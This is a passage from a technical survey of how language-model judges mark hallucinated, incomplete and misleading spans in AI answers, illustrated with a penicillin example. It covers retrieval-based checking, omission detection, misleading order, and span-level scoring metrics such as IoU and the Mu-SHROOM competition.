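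For the penicillin answer, the reference "Alexander Fleming discovered it in 1928" would expose the wrong year. It would not help the judge check the hospital or the usable drug, and a strict judge might flag both. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports a similar problem: of 624 answers that a judge compared with references, it wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references were incomplete. A match with the reference is therefore strong evidence that a span is correct, but a mismatch should be checked again against other evidence.

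Judges don't always follow the reference, either. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct references with wrong ones and found that many judges ignored the new reference when it conflicted with what they had learned in training. Common changes to the prompt didn't solve the problem. Ignoring a wrong reference may be useful if the goal is to find the truth, but a judge that checks faithfulness to a school handout must accept 1929 if the handout gives that year.

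A judge may check the answer against one it generates itself. On one set of short questions, Kumar and colleagues' judge flagged 20% of correct answers when given only the answer and 54% when also given the question. They suspect that the question led the judge to generate its own answer and reject anything different, though the two prompts were also worded differently.

### Pages found by search

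When nobody has supplied evidence, the judge can search for it, and some judges do so only when they are unsure. The process has four steps, each of which can fail:

1. The judge writes a query. Searching for "Fleming turned penicillin into a usable drug" may mostly find pages about Fleming, while "who purified penicillin" is more likely to find Florey.
2. A search engine selects pages. It can match the words of the query, compare meanings, or do both.
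3. A program chooses passages from those pages, because they are usually too long to show the judge in full. The sentence about Florey may be lost here even if the search found the right page.
4. The judge reads the passages and decides whether they support the claim, contradict it or leave it open.

The choice of passages may make a large difference. Hong, Markchom and colleagues (*NCL-UoR at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, 2025) got their best results in the Mu-SHROOM competition with full web pages. Versions that used only search abstracts or the first 200 characters of Wikipedia articles did worse, but they also differed in other ways, such as how they chose keywords.

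*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) followed the evidence for 293 claims through the whole fact-checking process to find which steps cause the errors. The judge, a small model with 9 billion parameters, read at most eight passages per claim. The system first searched tiny collections of evidence that annotators had already chosen. The judge received all the necessary evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. Yet the system answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that the evidence should have settled, and the judge had all the necessary evidence for 33 of them.

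In 15 of the 33 cases, the judge itself abstained. In the other 18, automatic safety rules overrode it. One rule required extra proof for claims about what someone had said. The word "declared" triggered it for a claim about the date of a county's first coronavirus case, and the rule blocked a correct verdict, a kind of error that more searching can't fix.

The researchers then searched all of Wikipedia for evidence on the 193 claims based on it. The judge still received complete evidence for 109 of the 128 claims that had any, and it did about as well on those 128 as before. But it got 51 of the 65 unsettled claims wrong, up from 16, almost always by calling them true or false. A search of millions of passages nearly always finds something related, and the judge seems to have treated related text as proof. Some of these true-or-false verdicts may have been right, because the annotators hadn't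 read all of Wikipedia.

When the researchers searched archived web pages to check 100 real-world claims, accuracy fell from 65% to 36%. The archives contained all of the annotators' cited pages for only 39 claims, and the search gave the judge all of them for only 6. Letting the model ask follow-up questions or plan its own searches took at least twice as many model calls, with no clear gain in accuracy. Larger models may use extra searches better.

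#### When the page is silent or wrong

The judge can flag a correct span just because the retrieved page doesn't mention it. For example, the Nobel page on Fleming doesn't mention St Mary's Hospital, so the judge could run another search for the hospital before flagging it.

The judge can also make the opposite mistake, which is harder to notice. If a page wrongly gives 1929 as the year of the discovery, the judge may accept that date and cite the page. Even well-regarded sites need checking. In a sample of Wikipedia articles about people, *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2025) found that the cited sources didn't support 26.5% of the claims in the main text. Those claims may still be true, but a judge that relies on the article can't identify any that are false.

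Pages can also disagree. *ElementCheck* (2026) instructs the judge to call a claim refuted only if no search result supports the disputed part, so one page with the wrong year is enough to change the verdict on "1929" from refuted to "not enough evidence". Counting the pages on each side isn't safe either, because several may have copied the same mistake.

### Why evidence needs a date

A page that was correct when written can be out of date by the time a judge reads it. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about the world's most populous country in a test from May 2023. The reference answer is China, but by 2025 the correct answer was India, so a judge using that reference would flag the correct answer as wrong.

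Jiang and colleagues found that, for questions with changing answers in five popular tests, 24–64% of the reference answers were out of date by July 2025. On 17–24% of these questions, depending on the test, GPT-4o mini gave the current answer but was marked wrong against the old reference. These figures are approximate because the automatic search for current answers was only about 90% accurate. On one test, a small Qwen model's answers matched current facts slightly more often than they matched the old references. When the model also read the old passages that came with the questions, its answers matched the old references more often, by 12 percentage points.

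In *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked several chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. The chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current. They also sometimes gave rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere, so some evidence needs to be labelled with the place it applies to as well as its date.

The judge should receive the date of each page and the date of the answer. An answer from 2022 that named China as the most populous country was correct at the time. The judge should flag it if the user wants to know whether it is safe to reuse today, but not if the user only wants to know whether it was right when written.

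### REFIND: comparing probabilities with and without evidence

A program can also use evidence without asking a model for a verdict. Lee and Yu (2025), in *REFIND at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, measure how retrieved text changes the probability that a model would write each token of the answer. For each question, a keyword search finds ten Wikipedia documents and a second model picks the best five. REFIND then calculates a context sensitivity ratio (CSR) for each token:

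CSR = log P(token | documents, question, earlier tokens) ÷ [log P(token | question, earlier tokens) + ε]

Here P is the probability of the token given everything after the vertical bar, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. REFIND flags every token whose ratio reaches a chosen threshold. These invented probabilities show how the ratio behaves:

| Probability without documents | Probability with documents | CSR |
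|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.05 | 4.3 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 2.0 |

A ratio above 1 means the documents made the token less likely. In one of Lee and Yu's examples, a model wrote that Chance the Rapper debuted in 2011. The retrieved text dated his first mixtape to 2012, and REFIND flagged "2011".

Lee and Yu tested strict thresholds, between 0.1 and 0.4. A token whose probability doesn't change has a ratio of 1, so REFIND flags it. A token goes unflagged only if the documents make it much more likely, so the method can easily flag correct details that the documents omit. Another weakness, shown in the last row of the table, is that when the model is almost certain of a token, a tiny drop in probability can double the ratio. The probabilities also depend on wording, so an unusual but accurate phrase may look suspicious.

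REFIND's overlap with the human marks averaged 0.36 across nine languages. A system that corrected the answer and compared the two versions scored 0.28, and a small trained classifier scored 0.03. On English answers, REFIND scored about 0.35, while the Santa Cruz team's direct marking scored 0.56. REFIND also requires the model's token probabilities, which many chat services don't provide.

### Labelling entities with web search

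Obeso and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 with web search to label the entities in long answers, then trained their detectors on the labels. They instructed the model to count a real name as wrong if it is in the wrong place, to ignore small technicalities, and to look for things the writer had clearly made up. The model might therefore not flag a date off by one year, like the one in the penicillin answer.

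The labelling model sometimes hallucinated too. In one case it criticized a claim about an investment in Facebook that wasn't in the answer. A program therefore discarded any span it couldn't find in the original text. This check removes invented quotations but can't correct wrong labels on real ones.

In one of the team's two main tests of the labels, a person searched the web to check 50 entities without seeing the model's labels. The person's judgments matched the labels for 84% of the entities, though with such a small sample the true rate could plausibly be from about 71% to 92%. The test also didn't cover errors that the model never picked out.

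For the second test, a model rewrote passages from Wikipedia as 100 chatbot-style answers and inserted 904 errors, such as wrong dates and numbers. The labelling model found 729 of them, or 80.6%. It missed the other 175 because it never selected them for checking, and it labelled every altered span it did select as unsupported or unverifiable. It also wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities it checked. At these rates, if one entity in ten were wrong, only about a third of its flags would mark real errors. Natural errors may be harder to find, because the inserted ones are easy to look up on Wikipedia.

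On long answers, the best detectors trained on these labels caught about 70% of the entities labelled as hallucinated while wrongly flagging 10% of the supported ones.

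## Omissions and misleading statements

Span marking works best when the fault lies in particular words. An omission has no words to mark, and a misleading passage can consist entirely of true claims. The Nobel clause in the penicillin answer is hard to flag because its fault is leaving out the two other winners. It may also mislead readers into thinking that Fleming won the prize alone.

### What counts as incomplete

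Every answer omits almost everything one could say about its subject, so an omission is a fault only if answering the question requires the missing information. The Nobel clause is incomplete if the user asks who won the prize for penicillin, but not if the user asks only for the year. In the worked example, the user didn't ask about the prize but did ask how penicillin became a medicine, so omitting the Oxford team's work is the more serious fault.

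In *ASQA* (2022), a collection of long answers to ambiguous questions, a complete answer must contain the correct short answer to every reading of the question.

*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares several definitions of completeness used by medical researchers. Some measure an answer against a reference, and others require it to address every part of the patient's question. The paper itself counts an answer as incomplete if an omission could lead a patient to make an unsafe decision or delay care. An answer that explains a drug's benefits but leaves out a dangerous interaction might address every part of the question and still be incomplete under the paper's definition. A judge's prompt therefore needs to state which definition applies.

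An answer can also be incomplete and incorrect at the same point. The penicillin answer falsely credits Fleming with the usable drug and omits the Oxford team, who should get the credit. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), the experts applied both labels in such cases.

### Ways to record an omission

| Method | Record for the Nobel clause | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
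| Attach it to the nearest relevant words | A flag on "received the Nobel Prize for it in 1945" | The flagged words are true, so a program that deletes flagged text removes correct information |
| Mark an insertion point | Position 178, just before the final full stop | Other positions would do as well, and a mark with no length can't overlap a human's mark |
| List missing items separately | "Florey and Chain shared the prize" | The item has no position, so it needs its own scoring |
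| Mark the source passage left out | The Nobel page's statement that each man received a third | There must be a source, and the reader has to look at two texts |

The phrase "with Florey and Chain" would fit equally well after "it", eight characters earlier, so a scorer would have to accept both insertion points.

In *Localizing and Mitigating Errors in Long-form Question Answering*, Sachdeva, Song and colleagues (2024) had experts in seven fields check answers to 698 questions from a Reddit forum. The experts could highlight words that lacked detail, or label the whole answer if relevant information was missing. Of the highlighted parts, 36% were phrases, 35% were sentences and 30% ran over several sentences.

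The whole-answer labels caused problems when the team trained a model to find incomplete sentences, because they had to copy each label onto every sentence in the answer. In an answer about mortgages, all eight sentences were labelled incomplete because the answer as a whole didn't mention certain disadvantages. The trained model, Llama 2 13B, chose the same sentences as the experts in 37% of cases, chose a neighbouring sentence in 24%, and did neither in 39%. Without training, it matched the experts in 24% of cases.

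Even rough error locations helped a little with repairs. When another model rewrote answers from a second Reddit collection, an automatic checker found errors in 6.1% of the rewrites made after a general request for completeness and accuracy, and in 3.8% of those made after sentence-level feedback.

In translation, a detector can mark an omission by highlighting the untranslated words in the source, and the same approach suits summaries. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) puts red flags on unsupported sentences in medical summaries and blue flags on source sentences that a judge considers both important and missing from the summary. The system caught about 90% of the omissions that GPT-5 had labelled. The blue flags covered about two sentences per document for short X-ray reports, but for long hospital records they covered 236, or 66% of the source, so checking them saves the reader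 little work.

For general questions, a separate list of omissions is probably the best choice, with each omission linked to the nearest relevant words in the answer, if any exist. The list shows what is missing, and a program can add that information without deleting anything.

### Checking against required points

Claim splitting can't find omissions, however well the judge checks each claim, because it measures only precision, the share of the answer's claims that are true. Measuring completeness requires a second list, of points the answer should contain. For the penicillin question, the list could include Fleming's discovery of the substance, the date of 1928, and its purification by Florey, Chain and their colleagues.

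| Answer | True claims | Required points covered |
|---|---|---|
| The original answer | 5 of 7 (71%) | 1 of 3 |
| "Fleming discovered penicillin." | 1 of 1 (100%) | 1 of 3 |
| "Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928." | 2 of 2 (100%) | 2 of 3 |
| "Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928, and Florey, Chain and their colleagues purified it." | 3 of 3 (100%) | 3 of 3 |

Cutting the original answer down to three words raises its precision to 100% without making it any more complete.

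#### Why an open question fails

One could instead ask a language-model judge whether anything is missing. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested this on notes of medical consultations. They checked the notes against the transcripts, then made 293 copies with a fact removed and 202 with a fact added or altered. They measured how often a judge rated the flawed copy below the original, counting ties as half, so guessing gives 0.5. Across eight prompt designs, this rate was 0.79–0.94 for added or altered facts but only 0.50–0.63 for omissions.

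Those figures overstate how well the judges would do in practice, where nobody has the intact note for comparison. On single notes, the design that ranked the pairs best flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of intact ones. Rewording the prompt, taking several votes and optimizing the prompt automatically didn't fix this.

Fox and colleagues attribute the judge's difficulty with omissions to the lack of any text to examine. *AbsenceBench* (2025) found the same weakness with simpler material. It showed models poems, number sequences and code changes alongside versions with pieces deleted. An ordinary text-comparison program would find every deletion, but according to Fox and colleagues, models' F1 scores were 86–99.5% for spotting insertions and fell by an average of 57% for deletions.

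Splitting the open question into many small ones worked far better. One of Fox and colleagues' systems lists the facts in the transcript without access to the note, grades their importance, and checks whether each one is in the note. When it flags every note that lacks a critical fact, it catches only 25% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flags 2.7% of intact ones. Each flag identifies the missing fact.

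Most of the gain came from judging each fact separately. An ordinary judge's result rose only from 0.57 to 0.63 when it was given the list but still asked for one overall score, whereas a verdict on each fact gave 0.79. Averaging those verdicts makes omissions hard to detect, because one missing fact among nearly 40 barely changes the average. Intact notes covered 95.3% of the listed facts, and notes with an omission covered 92.9%.

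#### Where the list comes from

A list of required facts that is too long makes nearly every answer look incomplete. Fox and colleagues tried one method that extracted about 62 facts per consultation and flagged any note that didn't cover them all. It flagged 98.7% of the intact notes, since no reasonable note records everything said in a consultation.

For general questions, which have no transcript to draw on, *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (2025) uses a collection of reference texts. In one version, a model writes questions about the facts in these texts, answers them separately from the texts and from the answer being tested, and compares the results.

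If a model has to write the list from its own knowledge, the advantage may disappear. DeLucia and colleagues had models write a checklist for each of 108 medical questions and then check answers against it. The AUROC was 0.50–0.51, no better than guessing, and GPT-5 mini called almost every answer incomplete. The lists can also have gaps. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) studies models that leave out acceptable items when asked to list them all, using tasks where a program can compute the full set, such as picking every word with a double letter from a given list. Checking an answer against the list won't reveal a point missing from both, so a person should review the list if many answers will depend on it.

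### True claims that mislead

A passage misleads if it leads a reasonable reader to a false belief. Each of these examples contains only true statements:

| Form | Example | False belief |
|---|---|---|
| Selective truth | "Fleming received the Nobel Prize for penicillin in 1945." | He won it alone |
| False implication | "Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928, and a pure form followed at the start of the 1940s." | Fleming purified it |
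| Overgeneralization | "Penicillin kills bacteria." | It kills all bacteria |
| Misleading order or causation | "Fleming won the Nobel Prize for penicillin. Florey and Chain produced a pure form of it." | The purification came after the prize, or because of it |

Selective truth overlaps with omission, but it can be a fault even when the question doesn't require the missing information. It may describe the Nobel clause in the worked example better than omission does. A more serious case is an answer that presents one side of a dispute as if all the evidence supported it.

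Overgeneralization often comes from a true statement about a different case. *MisleadQA* (2026) gave six models multiple-choice questions that they could answer correctly unaided, and added a true statement outside the question's scope. The models switched to the wrong answer suggested by the statement 29% of the time on average, with five models at 16–26% and one at 73%. False statements within the question's scope misled them 75% of the time. These models were answering questions, but a model that judges answers could presumably make the same mistake when it reads evidence about the wrong case.

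To check a misleading passage, a judge has to write down the belief it creates. For example, an answer may imply that Fleming purified penicillin without saying so. Once the judge writes that claim down, it can be checked against the page on Florey, which contradicts it. The judge can then flag the words that create the impression and give the implied claim as the reason. However, the judge may invent implications that no reader would draw. *RCMN* (2026) tested models on misleading public messages and found that the models could often tell how readers would interpret a message, but were much less reliable at identifying how it misled, especially when that depended on omitted information.

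#### MontageLie

*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduces MontageLie, the clearest test of misleading order, built from 1,303 summaries of television episodes and books. In one example, a man is violent before a breakup, and the woman later goes out with someone else. The deceptive version puts the outing first, so that it seems to have provoked the violence.

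GPT-4o mini split each accurate summary into events, and a program shuffled them. The model then wrote a new text from the shuffled list, adding one event at a time as the next thing that happened. The degree of shuffling is the share of event pairs in the wrong order:

shuffle degree = pairs in the wrong order ÷ [n(n − 1) ÷ 2]

Here n is the number of events. The discovery, the purification and the prize form three pairs. Moving the prize ahead of the purification reverses one pair, which gives 0.33. Zheng and colleagues made four versions of each summary, from "easy" (0.80–0.90) to "extreme" (0.05–0.15), because a text with fewer reversals is harder to tell from the original.

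They measured how well each method scored accurate summaries above deceptive ones, using AUROC:

| Method | Easy | Extreme | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini reading the whole text | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| AlignScore, a trained model that checks sentences | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| FActScore with GPT-4o mini, checking claims | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| DoveScore with GPT-4o mini, checking claims and order | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.65 |

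A model that checked claims one by one did no better than guessing, but it did somewhat better when it read the whole text. Splitting the text into separate claims removes the order of events, which is itself a fact.

DoveScore, the team's own method, also accounts for the order of events. It separates events from lasting facts, checks both, and multiplies the share of correct events by one minus their shuffle degree. The reordered penicillin story would score 0.67 instead of 1, because all three events are true but one of the three pairs is reversed. But DoveScore barely beat the plain judge on average and did slightly worse on the extreme versions.

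The tested models were fairly small and are now old, so current ones may do much better. The methods also gave each text a single score and did not have to mark the words that created the false impression. When two events are reversed, the mentions of both events create that impression together, so the record needs two linked spans.

### One prompt or separate passes

A single prompt can cover incorrect, incomplete and misleading parts together, as in the worked example. This costs less than three separate passes and lets the judge take into account how the faults are connected. But adding a fault type can make the judge flag more texts overall, including correct ones. Fox and colleagues added a completeness check to a prompt for medical texts in which the only errors were wrong statements. The judge flagged 97% of the faulty texts, up from 88%, but false alarms rose from 53% to 73%, and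 it was no better at telling faulty texts from correct ones.

The best method also depends on the fault. These are Fox and colleagues' results for ranking a flawed note below the intact one:

| Approach | Added or altered facts | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary judge | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| Separate check of each required fact | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| One call that lists the facts first, with time to reason | 0.98 | 0.67 |

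The ordinary judge and the fact-by-fact check have opposite strengths, which is a good reason to run both. However, the single call is a serious alternative because it caught 37% of the notes with omissions, more than the fact-by-fact system, at about a tenth of the cost for one note. It also wrongly flagged more intact notes (6.2%) and didn't name the missing fact. Some of its advantage over the ordinary judge came from reasoning, which the ordinary judges weren't allowed to do.

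Dividing the prompt by criterion isn't enough. A method that scored several qualities separately, but still asked an open question about each, reached only 0.57 on omissions. In translation, Xu and colleagues had a model choose the relevant error types, then search again with the definitions of those types. This worked less well than having trained classifiers choose the types.

The case is stronger for separate passes that check the answer in different ways. The first compares the answer's words with the evidence, the second looks for each required point in the answer, and the third writes down what the answer implies and checks that. None of these studies compared such a system with a single combined prompt for marking spans. Such a system would also need a rule for duplicates, since the first two passes would both report the missing credit to the Oxford team.

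### How far people agree

People can agree fairly well on omissions when they have a source and a clear definition. In Bedi and colleagues' study, two clinicians marked important source sentences that a summary had left out. This was a demanding test because they had to choose the same sentences, and the F1 score between them was 0.85 for hospital records and 0.72 for conversations with patients.

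Graders agree less readily on how much an omission matters. Fox and colleagues first had two models grade the importance of missing details without written rules. The models' kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was only 0.18. A different pair of models, given written rules, reached 0.66. Two clinicians using those rules matched the existing grades on 25 of 32 findings and differed by one grade on the other seven.

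Judges and clinicians can agree that an answer is incomplete but disagree about what is missing. When DeLucia and colleagues' judges and clinicians both called an answer incomplete, they cited the same omission in only 25% of cases and entirely different ones in 30%. GPT-5 mini made these comparisons, so the figures are approximate. For an answer about lifting weights in pregnancy, the clinician wanted a warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the judge wanted a list of symptoms and conditions that should stop the exercise. A program that revised the answer based on the judge's flag would have added the list but not the warning.

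The evidence on misleading passages is much weaker. Two people checked the MontageLie texts and agreed completely on whether the reordering had changed the meaning, but the agreement test covered only five sets. They also had the accurate summary for comparison, which makes the task much easier than noticing a false impression without one.

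## Scoring predicted spans against human marks

Researchers test a judge by comparing its flags with reference marks, the spans that human annotators marked in the same answers. Often the judge's flag and the reference mark cover the same error but start or end in different places. The judge's score then depends on how the measure treats these differences.

### Exact matches and overlap

Suppose the annotators marked "1929" in the penicillin answer and the judge flagged "in 1929". Exact matching counts a flag as correct only if it starts and ends where a reference mark does. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, recall is the share of reference marks that the judge found, and F1 combines them:

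F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Here the exact-match F1 is 0, the same as if the judge had flagged "London".

Character F1 uses the same formula but counts characters instead of spans. The judge marked seven characters, counting the space, and four of them are in the reference. Precision is 4/7, recall is 4/4, and character F1 is 8/11, or 0.73. Token F1 counts tokens. If each word is one token, precision is 1/2, recall is 1/1, and token F1 is 0.67. *SOPO* (2026), which trains models to mark errors, uses character F1 but calls it span F1, so its scores are not comparable with exact-match scores of the same name.

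Intersection over union (IoU), the overlap score quoted earlier for the Mu-SHROOM systems, is the number of characters that both the judge and the human marked, divided by the number that either marked. For "in 1929", it is 4/7, or 0.57. Huang and Lane point out that IoU and F1 rise and fall together when both count the same units, since F1 = 2 × IoU ÷ (1 + IoU). They therefore always rank two judges the same way on a single answer, but their averages over several answers can disagree. A judge with IoUs of 1.0 and 0.1 on two answers has a higher average IoU than a judge with 0.5 on both (0.55 to 0.50), but a lower average F1 (0.59 to 0.67).

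Other measures count whole spans but accept imperfect matches. *ToolHACE* (2026), a dataset of answers from models that use tools, pairs each flag with a reference mark and requires an IoU above 0.75. *HalluPeer* (2026), a test on scientific peer reviews, reports exact matches alongside a lenient score that accepts any flag sharing at least one token with a reference mark. These are the scores for three possible flags when the reference is "1929":

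| Measure | "in 1929" | "29" | The whole first sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-match F1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F1 with IoU above 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| IoU | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Character F1 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| F1 with any shared token | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The most lenient measure gives full marks for flagging an entire sentence when only one year in it is wrong. The 0.75 IoU threshold prevents that, but it penalizes small boundary errors more on short spans. A flag on a year fails if it includes three extra characters, while a flag on a 100-character passage with the same three extra characters still has an IoU of 0.97.

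Counting characters has a different drawback, which is that long errors dominate the score. If the reference marks are "1929" and "turn it into a usable drug", a judge that finds only the longer one has a recall of 87%, and a judge that finds only the date has 13%. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023) avoids this by averaging the fraction of each reference span that the judge covered, so both judges would get 50%. It calculates precision the same way from the predicted spans.

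### Splits, merges and averages

A judge may split one error into several flags. If it flags "turn it into" and "usable drug" separately, it covers 23 of the 26 characters in the reference mark, for an IoU of 0.88. It scores 0 under both exact matching and the 0.75 threshold, because each piece covers less than half of the mark. The judge can also merge two errors. A single flag from "1929" to "usable drug" covers both reference marks and 53 correct characters, so the IoU is 0.36.

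Belikova and Rykov adapted two measures from research on finding text in images, where software often breaks a line of text into pieces. DetEval accepts a split if the pieces together cover at least 80% of the reference mark and at least 40% of each piece lies inside that mark. It gives each span involved a credit of 0.8 instead of 1, so the split flag on the usable drug would score 0.8. CLEval counts characters and subtracts one for each extra piece, so recall would fall only from 23/26 to 22/26.

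Researchers can combine results from many answers by averaging the score for each answer, or by pooling all the characters and calculating one score. Suppose a judge marks a wrong four-digit year perfectly in one answer but finds only 50 characters of a 200-character error in another. The average IoU is 0.63, but the pooled IoU is 54/204, or 0.26. The two differ because averaging treats all answers equally, while pooling gives more weight to answers with more faulty text. Since this choice can more than halve the score, a reported IoU or F1 is hard to interpret unless the paper explains how it combined the answers.

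### Mu-SHROOM

The Mu-SHROOM competition of 2025 kept every annotator's marks, so its data show both what most people marked and how much they disagreed. For each of the 14 languages, the organisers read Wikipedia pages and wrote factual questions that the pages could answer. They had open-weight models answer each question several times, then picked one fluent answer that seemed to contain errors or be otherwise worth marking. The answers came from 38 models in total. Ten languages had about 150 test answers each, and the other four had about 100.

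At least three people marked each answer. Vázquez and colleagues turned their marks into two kinds of labels. A soft label is the share of annotators who marked a character. A hard label is a yes or no, depending on whether more than half of them did. Three annotators might have marked the penicillin answer like this:

| Words | Annotators who marked them | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
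| in | 1 of 3 | 0.33 | No |
| 1929 | 3 of 3 | 1.00 | Yes |
| turn it into a usable drug | 2 of 3 | 0.67 | Yes |

The official measures are IoU, which compares a system's spans with the hard labels, and Spearman correlation, which compares its probabilities with the soft labels, character by character. The correlation is 1 if the system's probabilities rank the characters in the same order as the soft labels do, and about 0 if the two rankings are unrelated. Because it uses only the rankings, it can't show whether the probabilities are well calibrated.

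Teams could submit spans, probabilities or both. If a team sent only probabilities, the organisers treated every character with a probability above 0.5 as marked. If it sent only spans, the organisers gave the marked characters a probability of 1 and the rest 0. They ranked teams by average IoU and used the correlation to break ties.

In total, 43 teams sent 2,618 submissions. The next table shows the winner in each language, along with how closely the annotators agreed with one another:

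| Language | Winning team | IoU | Correlation | Annotator agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | UCSC | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Hindi | CCNU | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Catalan | UCSC | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Persian | AILS-NTUA | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Arabic | MSA | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| English | iai_MSU | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Finnish | UCSC | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| French | Deloitte | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
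| Swedish | UCSC | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| German | UCSC | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Basque | MSA | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Chinese | YNU-HPCC | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| Czech | AILS-NTUA | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Spanish | ATLANTIS | 0.53 | 0.01 | 0.51 |

The Santa Cruz team (UCSC) won five languages, more than any other team. The winners were well ahead of the typical entry. In English, for example, the average IoU across teams was 0.40. However, Vázquez and colleagues generally found no statistically significant differences between neighbouring ranks.

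The Spanish winner shows why the competition needed both measures. Its spans matched the hard labels better than any other team's, but its probabilities were useless for ranking characters. An English entry from the HausaNLP team had the opposite problem, with a correlation of 0.42 and an IoU of 0.03. This can happen when a system orders the characters fairly well but gives nearly all of them probabilities below the 0.5 cutoff. A lower cutoff could then raise its IoU without changing the model.

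### How much annotators disagree

The agreement figures in the table are hard to compare across languages because having more annotators can lower them. Each figure is the number of characters the average annotator marked, divided by the number that at least one annotator marked. If two people mark "1929" and a third marks "in 1929", agreement is (4 + 4 + 7) ÷ (3 × 7), or 0.71. If nine people mark "1929" and a tenth marks "in 1929", it falls to 0.61, even though a smaller share of the group disagrees. English, Spanish and Chinese had more annotators per answer than most languages, which explains part of their low agreement. When the organisers recalculated the figures with fewer annotators, agreement rose, but some of the gap remained.

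Belikova and Rykov used the English marks to measure how well a person would score under the same test as a detection system. They had 1,665 sets of marks for 154 answers, or about 11 per answer. They treated each annotator in turn as the system under test and used the other annotators' marks as the reference. They built one reference from the characters that a majority of the others had marked, and a second from every character that at least one of them had marked.

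| Measure | Against the majority | Against anyone's marks |
|---|---|---|
| Exact-match F1 | 0.288 | 0.071 |
| Character F1 | 0.653 | 0.568 |
| IoU | 0.561 | 0.462 |
| DetEval | 0.574 | 0.239 |
| CLEval | 0.626 | 0.559 |
| Span Coverage F1 | 0.410 | 0.750 |

People who read the same guidelines averaged an exact-match F1 of only 0.288, so a judge's score means little without a human score on the same data. The winning English system's IoU of 0.65 was higher than the 0.561 that the average annotator got against the majority. The comparison is rough because the official reference included every annotator, but the result makes sense, since a system can learn what most people mark, while each annotator has individual habits. The higher score doesn't show that the system is better at finding out what is true.

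Much of the disagreement is only about how far a span should extend. In 22% of the pairs where both annotators marked something but chose different characters, one person's marks lay entirely inside the other's and formed the same number of separate spans. For example, one person might mark "1929" and the other "in 1929".

#### Span Coverage F1

Belikova and Rykov designed Span Coverage F1 for these cases. It treats a reference mark as a region in which the judge has to find the error:

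- precision is the share of predicted spans that lie entirely inside a reference span;
- recall is the share of reference spans that contain at least one complete predicted span.

The measure combines the two with the usual F1 formula. If the reference is "in 1929" and the judge flags "1929", the score is 1. If the reference is "1929" and the judge flags "in 1929", the score is 0, because the flag extends outside the reference region. The human score in the table rises from 0.410 to 0.750 when the reference includes everyone's marks, because a flag is more likely to fall entirely inside a larger region.

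Span Coverage F1 can give full credit for flagging a tiny part of an error. When Belikova and Rykov predicted a single character inside each reference span, Span Coverage F1 was 1.0, although the predictions covered only 3.1% of the marked characters on average and IoU was 0.031. In the penicillin answer, flagging the letter "t" in "turn" would count as finding the whole error about the usable drug. Belikova and Rykov therefore recommend reporting Span Coverage F1 alongside IoU or character F1.

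The problem may become serious if developers optimize a detector for this measure. *Enoki* (2026), a system that checks statements and maps them back to the text, chose the cutoffs for methods with continuous scores by maximizing Span Coverage F1 on labelled training data. For a method that scores individual tokens, this could favour a high cutoff that flags only the most suspicious token in each error. The detector would get a high score but show an editor very little of each error.

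#### A change of reference in 2026

SHROOM-Visions, a 2026 competition in the same series, used answers about images in English, French, Italian and Chinese. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines IoU differently from the 2025 competition. The reference now includes every character that any annotator marked, and the prediction includes every character with a probability above 0.

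If one of three annotators marked "in 1929" and the other two marked "1929", a judge that flags "in 1929" has an IoU of 0.57 under the 2025 rule and 1.0 under the 2026 rule. Under the lower 2026 cutoff, a judge that gives every character a probability of at least 0.01 has marked the whole answer, which developers may not expect. IoU scores from the two years are therefore not comparable, even apart from the change from text to images.

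### Credit for an empty prediction

If an answer has no errors and the judge marks nothing, IoU is 0 divided by 0. Mu-SHROOM's rule sets the score to 1 in this case, and to 0 if the judge marks anything in an error-free answer. The correlation has a similar rule. This is reasonable for a single answer, because the judge should leave a correct answer unmarked. But a program that never marks anything then gets an average score equal to the share of error-free answers.

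The rule had little effect in Mu-SHROOM because very few answers were clean. A baseline that marked nothing ranked near the bottom, and one that marked everything had a higher IoU. In SHROOM-Visions, clean answers made up 15.5–25.5% of the test set, depending on the language. Marking nothing scored 0.155 in English, compared with 0.486 for the best system, and 0.256 in Chinese, nearly half the best system's 0.534.

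Srinivas Harish put the criticism in the title of a 2026 paper, *Half of a span-level hallucination score is credit for predicting nothing*. Vázquez and colleagues list it among the SHROOM-Visions papers as a discussion of how abstention, or returning no marks, affects the measures. The share of the score that comes from predicting nothing depends on the system and the data, but one competing team's results show that it can be half.

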